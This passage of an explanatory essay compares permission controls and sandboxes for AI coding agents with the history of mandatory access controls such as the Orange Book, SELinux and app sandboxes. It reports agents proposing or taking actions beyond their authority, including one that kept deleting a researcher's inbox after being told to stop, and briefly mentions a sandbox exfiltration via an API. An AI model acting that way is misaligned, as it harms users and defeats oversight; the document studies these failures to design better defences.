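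Anthropic began making auto mode the default in Claude Code in August 2026. By November, interactive sessions started in auto mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

Outside tests have found much higher error rates when the user's request is vague. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on 128 tasks. Many left the agent's permission unclear, for example by asking it to delete old test results without saying whose. Their automatic approvers allowed 54%, 93% and 80%, respectively, of the actions that broke the benchmark's limits. Stronger models did not reliably reduce these errors.

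This is partly unfair to the approvers, since 132 of the 143 forbidden actions broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in any tool's output. Adding the missing limits to the requests lowered the miss rates to between 8% and 26%, and the approvers also blocked fewer permitted actions. When the agents repeated the tasks with those limits stated, they proposed no forbidden actions. Adding one sentence to a request about whose files the agent may delete can therefore help more than improving the approver.

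### What the error rates mean for 1,000 actions

Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful and 990 are harmless. With the rates of 17% and 0.4%, the expected numbers are:

- harmful actions that run: 10 × 0.17 = 1.7
- harmful actions blocked: 10 × 0.83 = 8.3
- harmless actions blocked: 990 × 0.004 ≈ 4

About two thirds of the 12 or so blocks are correct, and the user does not have to answer 1,000 prompts. But at least one of the ten harmful actions gets through in about 84% of such runs, because the classifier's chance of stopping all ten is 0.83¹⁰, or about 16%.

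The same sum with the results of the August experiment gives a comparison between auto mode and people:

| Who approves | Harmful actions missed | Harmful actions that run, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, earlier figure | 17% | 1.7 |
| Auto mode, August 2026 | 11% | 1.1 |
| Paid testers, average | 86.4% | 8.6 |
| Paid testers after 50 or more prompts | about 95% | 9.5 |

The calculation uses an illustrative rate of one harmful action in 100. If the rate were one in 1,000, about five of every six blocks would be false alarms.

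It also assumes that the error rates apply to this agent's work. Anthropic measured the two rates on different samples, both from its own staff. At the rates Yang and colleagues found for Claude Code on vague requests, 5.4 harmful actions would run and the classifier would block 366 harmless ones.

Every action must also reach the classifier. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) cites an outside test in which 36.8% of actions did not reach it. If the same share of the ten harmful actions bypassed the classifier, nearly five would run instead of 1.7.

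Finally, the 84% is calculated as if the ten actions were independent, but an agent that rewords a blocked command gets another chance. The sums also count every harmful action equally, although one stolen SSH key can do more damage than several deleted files.

### When picking a file grants access to it

*User-Driven Access Control* (Roesner, Kohno and colleagues, 2012) proposed a way to avoid separate permission questions. The operating system supplies a button, called an access control gadget, that an app includes in its window for a resource such as the camera or the user's location. Pressing the button to take a photo also gives the app access to the camera. The file dialog for sandboxed Mac apps applies the same idea to documents. This seems to match what people expect. Lecture slides from the University of Washington (2018) report that 52% of 186 users already believed access worked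 this way and 68% wanted it to.

The idea works for an agent as long as the user makes the choice, as when a user selects a folder for Claude Cowork. A user could also choose the recipient of a reply, and the harness could then stop the agent from writing to anyone else.

Treating the choice of a file as a grant of access fails when the agent makes the choice. The agent chooses based on everything in its context, which may include a stranger's email. If its choice counted as a grant, it would have access to whatever it named, which would restore ambient authority. An agent that operates the screen could even press the access control gadgets itself, unless the operating system ignored simulated clicks.

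Some products let a model infer permission from the user's request. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested the Claude chatbot with a setting labelled "Needs approval". The chatbot created an email draft without asking and said it had inferred permission from the request. Such an inference may well be right, but the user did not make the decision and could only switch this behaviour off by revoking the tool entirely.

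Typing a target's name is closer to actually choosing it. In Yang and colleagues' tests, when the request included the target's name, Claude Code and Codex never proposed a forbidden action, and Qwen Code did so for 3% of requests. When the request gave only a range of tickets (entries in a task tracker) and the agent had to work out the targets, the rates rose to 38% for Claude Code, 63% for Codex and 34% for Qwen Code. A harness could therefore accept targets that the user named and check those that the agent worked out. This would not help much with an undiagnosed build error, because the user does not yet know which file to name.

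### Prompts for irreversible actions

It still makes sense to ask the user before an action that nobody can undo. Version control can reverse a bad edit to the project, but the assistant cannot take back an email, and a deleted mail archive may have no backup. An approver that misses one harmful action in nine is not good enough when a mistake is permanent. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

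If these were the only prompts, users would see few and might read them. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 76.6% said they already look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools make clear whether an action is reversible, and warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since the user may have been tired.

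Asking the user first may also keep agents within their authority. *DelegationBench* (2026) cites a benchmark in which agents exceeded their authority in 10.5% to 26.6% of runs, and did so less often when they had asked. However, the agents that asked may just have been more cautious in general.

The harness has to enforce the permission prompt, because the model may ignore an instruction to ask for approval. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from the researcher's inbox anyway, and carried on after the researcher told it to stop.

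In the running example, the assistant could read mail, edit the project and run the build in a sandbox without asking. It could also push to a separate branch that a colleague reviews before merging. The harness would prompt only before the assistant sent a message or permanently deleted something. The prompt would show the message's recipient and full text, or the list of items to be deleted, taken from the tool call rather than from the agent's description of it.

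Even a clear prompt will sometimes fail. In Yan's study, 12 of the 34 people who approved every action individually let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet they had not asked it to touch. Holding deleted files for 30 days or delaying outgoing messages by a few minutes, where a service can do so, protects users better than a prompt, because they can still correct a mistake after approving it.

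## How mandatory controls spread and where they were abandoned

Governments and software companies have spent more than forty years trying to get mandatory controls into everyday use. People who tire of a security control's prompts can often switch it off or buy a product without it. The success of these efforts has depended less on how strong each control was than on who could avoid it and who had to fix what it broke.

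### The Orange Book

In August 1983 the US Department of Defense published its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, known as the Orange Book. The armed forces wanted *multilevel* systems, which hold secrets at several classification levels on one machine and serve users with different clearances. The department had previously paid contractors to develop such systems. It now wanted commercial vendors to build them, and a centre at the National Security Agency would rate the vendors' systems.

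Lipner (2015), in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*, lists the evaluations by year. Added up, they come to 76:

| Class | Main requirement | Evaluations completed, 1984–1998 |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Discretionary control | 1 |
| C2 | Discretionary control with an audit trail | 32 |
| B1 | Mandatory labels | 28 |
| B2 | Labels, and a design based on a formal policy model | 6 |
| B3 | Also a convincing argument that the design fits the model | 5 |
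| A1 | Also a mathematical proof that it does | 4 |

The centre's staff expected vendors to start at C2, add labels to reach B1 and then move up. They called B1 "mandatory access control training wheels". Few vendors went beyond B1, and the counts overstate their number because they include several versions of the same product.

Evaluation was slow and unpredictable. An early draft of the criteria cited IBM's RACF, a security add-on for mainframes, as an example of a C2 product, but the evaluators rated it only C1, apparently because a new file could contain data left over from a deleted one. Vendors and evaluators argued about what counted as an object. For the lower classes, evaluators demanded design documents well beyond what the Orange Book seemed to require.

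Lack of demand hurt mandatory controls more. By 1990 commercial customers clearly did not want them, and the government itself bought few of the stronger systems. The Naval Research Laboratory had tried the Bell-LaPadula secrecy rules on a military email system and found that they made it almost unusable. An AI assistant that reads mail from many senders and replies to some of them would have the same difficulty.

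In 1987 a new policy, with the slogan "C2 by '92", required agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems. The policy led most vendors to have their standard products evaluated. But C2 includes no mandatory controls, so the government was asking for much less than the Orange Book's developers had hoped for.

The international Common Criteria replaced the Orange Book in 1999. In 2014 the scheme's American branch concluded that broad evaluations of operating systems did not improve security enough to justify their cost.

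Lipner thinks the Orange Book led researchers into several dead ends, including mandatory security, which he believes did more harm than good overall. That seems right for multilevel secrecy but too harsh for mandatory control in general. He saw little use of SELinux outside specialised national security work, but by the time his article appeared, new Android phones were already enforcing it on every process.

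### Digital's VAX security kernel

Lipner managed the group at Digital Equipment Corporation, then a leading computer maker, that tried to build an A1 system for its VAX computers. The system, called the VAX security kernel, was a virtual machine monitor. It ran several operating systems on one computer and kept them apart according to their secrecy levels, so customers could keep much of their existing software.

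The project took most of a decade:

- **1981–82:** Digital's engineers proposed the kernel, and a feasibility study came out in favour.
- **1984:** A research prototype was running.
- **Late 1989:** Full field tests began at customers' sites.
- **1990:** Digital cancelled the product.

The field tests went well, and the developers believed that the kernel could earn an A1 rating, although they never finished its formal specification. But by then the VAX model it ran on was slow and expensive compared with newer ones. Potential customers objected to the lack of support for Ethernet, the standard office network, which the developers had left out to save time. Many of those customers had also replaced shared computers with individual workstations. US export rules would have made it hard to sell the kernel even to close allies.

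Digital could have fixed the technical problems, but it did not expect to earn back the money it would have to spend. Lipner attributes the cancellation to an insufficient market. Government buyers often asked for high security in their tenders and then dropped the requirement, because a cheaper and more modern system was usually available without it. Honeywell got an A1 rating for its SCOMP system but sold fewer than 30 of the original version.

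High assurance took engineers' time and also delayed Digital's product until it was outdated. This drove away customers, leaving fewer to share the cost.

*Lessons from VAX/SVS for High-Assurance VM Systems* (Lipner, Jaeger and Zurko, 2012) draws lessons from the project about access control, layering, minimization and assurance. The project's basic design, isolation by virtual machine, has since become common. Data centres adopted virtual machines largely because they let many customers share hardware, so companies that would not have paid for isolation alone got it too. Claude Cowork now uses a virtual machine to confine an agent.

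### SELinux: from every program to a few services

Fedora, a free version of Linux sponsored by Red Hat, first tried SELinux in a test release in early 2004. The release used the National Security Agency's strict policy, which covered the whole system. Walsh (2004), in *What is SELinux targeted policy?*, recalls that this exposed hundreds of problems in the policy. SELinux also conflicted with the rest of the system on machines that users had customised in unexpected ways.

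Walters (2004), in *please try SELinux again*, reported that many of Fedora's own developers had switched SELinux off. This was an impression from talking to colleagues at Red Hat, not a count, but it matters because developers were better able than most users to repair a faulty policy. Some users also distrusted software from an intelligence agency. Jones (2004), in *Announcing the third test release of Fedora Core 2*, complained of meeting this suspicion "time and time again". By that release, in April 2004, SELinux was off by default.

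Red Hat's developers then wrote the *targeted* policy, which confined a few system services and left almost everything else in a domain called `unconfined_t`. Walsh lists nine policies, including those for the web server and the system logger. Administrators could turn off protection for the web server alone if SELinux stopped it from working the way they wanted. Linux Journal's *What's New in Fedora Core 3 SE Linux* reports that the next version of Fedora turned SELinux on by default with this policy, though users could disable it during installation or later.

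The policy could then grow gradually. Sundaram's *SElinux* (2006) counts about a dozen confined services in Fedora Core 3 and 91 in Fedora Core 4.

The services were a good choice because attackers could reach them over the network and because a web server needs much the same access on every machine. Red Hat could therefore test one policy for everybody. The strict policy also had to fit whatever programs people ran on their own machines, and the Fedora Project concluded that managing it on any non-default installation would take local expertise.

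Under this compromise, the targeted policy did not restrict ordinary login sessions. An assistant started from one would run unconfined even with SELinux enabled, with access to the SSH key and the mail archive.

Even with the targeted policy, many administrators kept switching SELinux off. One command stops enforcement on the whole machine and gets a blocked program working immediately, whereas finding the missing rule may take an afternoon. The habit became so well known that someone created a website called Stop Disabling SELinux.

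### Android and iOS

Google introduced SELinux to Android in stages. According to Android's security documentation, version 4.3 only logged violations, version 4.4 enforced the rules on a few critical services, and version 5.0 enforced them on everything. Google and the phone makers could therefore find missing rules before enforcement stopped anybody's phone from working.

Fedora had also scaled back to a few services and expanded from there, but Google had more control over the result. Phone makers that want to ship Google's apps must pass its compatibility tests, which check their SELinux policies. The owner of an ordinary phone has no setting to turn SELinux off. Phone makers did most of the extra work.

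Apple could go further with iOS because it had no established apps to break. When it opened the iPhone to outside developers in 2008, their apps had to run in a sandbox from the start, so they could not offer any that needed wider access to the phone. *sandboxing on macos* explains that sandboxing is still mandatory for third-party apps on Apple's mobile systems, and that developers cannot supply custom policies.

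The iOS sandbox is a policy module for Robert Watson's TrustedBSD framework. Watson's dissertation, *New approaches to operating system security extensibility* (2012), argues that an operating system should support many security policies through such modules rather than commit to one, because people did not agree on a policy and their requirements kept changing.

Watson looked back on the framework in a 2013 article, which he summarises in Light Blue Touchpaper's *CACM*. Besides FreeBSD and Apple's systems, Juniper's router software and a network-monitoring product from nCircle had adopted it. He thinks the project was right to provide common machinery for different models and to integrate it closely with how the kernel handles simultaneous operations. He regrets that the first design could not extend the system's own privileges or represent who had written an application.

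The list of adopters supports his argument, since Apple could use the framework with its own policy, written for apps. Apple would have had much less reason to use the framework if integrity levels had been built in.

### Sandboxes on desktop computers

Apple introduced a similar sandbox for Mac apps but could require it only in the Mac App Store, because Mac users can also install software from any website. The requirement applied to new apps from June 2012.

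Blochberger, Rieck and colleagues (2019), in *State of the Sandbox*, measured the difference this made. They downloaded thousands of free apps from Apple's store and others from MacUpdate, an independent download site. They started each app, waited about 30 seconds and used the operating system to check whether the app was in a sandbox. Pastukhova, Synytsia and Stulova, in *R+R*, repeated the study in 2024 and added open-source apps.

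| Source of the apps | In a sandbox, 2019 study | In a sandbox, 2024 study |
|---|---|---|
| Mac App Store | 93.5% of 8,366 | 99.1% of 4,314 |
| MacUpdate | 10.9% of 4,672 | 26.1% of 564 |
| Open-source apps from GitHub and Homebrew | – | 17.8% of 1,757 |

Almost all the exceptions in Apple's store in 2019 predated the rule. Pastukhova and colleagues obtained usable results for only a quarter of the 2,239 apps they selected from MacUpdate, so the two samples may not be comparable and the increase there is uncertain.

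The best evidence that the rule mattered comes from 173 apps that Blochberger and colleagues found both in the App Store and outside it. For 94 of them, only the App Store version used the sandbox. Another 53 used it in both versions, and 26 in neither. The developers of those 94 apps could make a sandboxed version, but released one without the sandbox where Apple allowed it. Some of the unsandboxed versions may have had features that the sandbox would have blocked, but they did not check this.

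Blochberger and colleagues found that developers generally asked for sensible permissions once they had to use the sandbox. Weather apps, for instance, often requested the user's location, and games requested very little. But outside the store, 95 of the 110 apps with separate helper programs had at least one helper with more rights than the app itself, usually because the helper had no sandbox. Local MCP servers leave a similar gap in Claude Code's sandbox.

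They also found six apps in Apple's store that declared the sandbox but ran without it. A bug prevented macOS from reading their permission files, and the apps started anyway. On the Mac, code running inside the app's own process sets up the sandbox as the app starts, whereas the iOS kernel stops an app that lacks its sandbox container. Apple fixed the bug, but users had no easy way to notice that the protection was missing.

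Windows developers had a similar choice. Microsoft required apps written for the Windows 8 store to run in AppContainer, but makers of established desktop programs would have had to rewrite them to comply. Microsoft later let desktop programs into the store with a "full trust" declaration, which lets them run outside AppContainer, so a packaged Windows app may have no sandbox.

On Linux, Flathub and the Snap Store distribute apps in two formats, Flatpak and Snap, that come with sandbox permissions. In the first analysis of these permissions, cited by Pastukhova and colleagues, Dunlap, Enck and Reaves (2022) studied 283 apps available in both formats. They found that 90.1% of the Snap versions ran in a sandbox the app could not tamper with, compared with only 58.3% of the Flatpak versions. One version of an app often had broad file access that the other worked without. A sandboxed text editor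 that can write anywhere in the home folder can still change the user's startup scripts.

### The cases compared

The table compares these cases with the main agent sandboxes as of late 2026. The last column covers the burden on users when a control blocks legitimate work, which is usually why people remove it.

| Control | Who wrote the policy | Who could switch it off or avoid it | Did existing software have to change? | Who bore the cost when it blocked legitimate work |
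|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilevel systems, B2 and above | Government set the secrecy rules; vendors built them in | Buyers, by choosing another product | Often | Vendors and military users |
| SELinux, strict policy | National Security Agency and Fedora developers | The machine's administrator | Not by design, but customised systems broke | Users and administrators |
| SELinux, targeted policy | Mostly Red Hat and Fedora developers | The administrator, for one service or all | Rarely | Administrators, then policy maintainers |
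| SELinux on Android | Google and phone makers | Google and phone makers | System components, but few apps | Phone makers |
| iOS app sandbox | Apple | Apple | There were no established apps | App developers |
| macOS App Sandbox | Developers, from Apple's list of permissions | Developers, by selling outside Apple's store | Often | App developers |
| Flatpak and Snap | Package maintainers | Maintainers, with broad permissions; users, with overrides or another package | Sometimes | Maintainers and users |
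| Codex sandbox, **on by default** | OpenAI, then users or administrators | Users, unless an administrator forbids it | Rarely, but some commands fail | Users |
| Claude Code sandbox, **off by default** | Anthropic, then users or administrators | Users, by never turning it on | Rarely, but some commands fail | Users |
| Claude Cowork virtual machine, **always on** | Anthropic; users choose the folders | No ordinary switch, but local MCP servers run outside | Tools must work inside the machine | Users and Anthropic |
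| Microsoft Execution Containers, **if the agent uses them** | Mostly the agent's developer | The agent's developer | The agent must support them | Developers and users |

The mandatory controls that spread furthest were hard to avoid, and most of the problems they caused fell to a company that could fix them. For example, a developer whose app was blocked by the iOS sandbox had to change it before anyone could install it. On Fedora, the strict SELinux policy left users to deal with blocked programs themselves, and they could switch SELinux off.

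Coding agents resemble the Fedora case in that respect, because the user who loses time when the sandbox blocks a build can usually remove the sandbox. Their makers have avoided Fedora's other mistake by sandboxing only the agent's commands, so the sandbox cannot stop the rest of the machine from working. But many users readily give up protection to avoid interruptions, for example by skipping Claude Code's permission checks.

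Claude Cowork is closer to iOS. Its users mostly do office work and don't have compilers and scripts that must run inside the boundary, so Anthropic could make the virtual machine mandatory.

A company can set mandatory controls for its own staff, as Apple does for its users and as OpenAI does with its requirements file for Codex. An individual who administers their own laptop has nobody to set such controls for them, so the default matters a great deal.

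Android's staged approach would also suit parts of an agent system. An MCP server for mail or the program that pushes code does much the same thing every day, so its maker could log violations for a few weeks, fix the policy and then enforce it. This would work much less well for the assistant's shell commands, which change with each request. Fedora left programs with such varied needs unconfined, but in an agent system the shell commands are the part most exposed to a stranger's instructions.

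### Whether AI can make assurance affordable

Developers of the early multilevel systems also had to prove that their systems worked, and the cost of doing so has changed sharply since then. The best record of the earlier cost is for LOCK, a secure computer system that continued the Secure Ada Target project, where type enforcement began. In *Cost Profile of a Highly Assured, Secure Operating System*, Smith (2001) used audited time sheets to work out how the money was spent.

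The main development effort ran from 1987 to 1992 and cost about $23 million. Writing the security-critical software took 64,448 hours. The formal specifications, proofs and related checks took another 37,581:

37,581 ÷ 64,448 ≈ 58% extra

Formal methods found 68% of the security flaws detected in LOCK's critical mechanisms, but they were less useful on the system as a whole. When the team turned LOCK into a military mail guard, which controls email between networks of different secrecy levels, only 14% of the flaws they detected were of a kind that formal methods could find. The rest involved matters such as reliability, which the formal model did not cover.

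The proofs also covered only the design. The team tried to specify the code in the same detail, but this was too complex for the software of the late 1980s, and they matched the specification to the code for only a few parts. LOCK never completed an A1 evaluation, because the small company that had taken over the project could not risk the expense of a review. The company instead gave its assurance documents directly to customers. The first mail guard went into service in 1994.

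Proof of the code itself came much later. Heiser and Elphinstone describe seL4 as the first operating-system kernel with a complete formal verification of its implementation. The verification took 20 person-years, roughly as much labour as the formal work on LOCK's design.

AI has greatly reduced the work such proofs take. In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it found. Anthropic describes the work in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). A computer checks each proof, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote it. But the properties can be narrow. For example, one proof shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error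 on any input up to a set size.

Easier proofs would have removed only part of the work of building the early systems. If LOCK's formal work had taken no time, the project would have saved 37,581 of the 211,391 hours in Smith's breakdown, or 18%. The team would still have had to design, write and test the system.

The saving in time could matter more. Digital's kernel was outdated when it reached customers, and every later version would have needed new proofs and another evaluation. If a model can repair the proofs within days of a code change, a vendor can offer a product that is both verified and current. But faster proofs would not have lifted the export restrictions or persuaded buyers to pay for mandatory controls they didn't want.

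For agents, the best candidates for proof are the small programs that enforce the rules, such as the proxy that adds a credential to a code push. Anthropic's serious sandbox failures occurred in custom software of this kind. It is now practical to prove that such a proxy never forwards a push to any repository except the one the user chose. Most of the sandboxes also depend on the Linux kernel, and proving the whole kernel correct is a far larger job.

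The proof would still guarantee only the property that someone had specified. A proof that Claude Cowork's proxy permitted only the listed domains would have been valid but would not have prevented the upload through Anthropic's API. To prevent that, someone would first have had to specify the rule about session tokens, which Anthropic added only after the attack.
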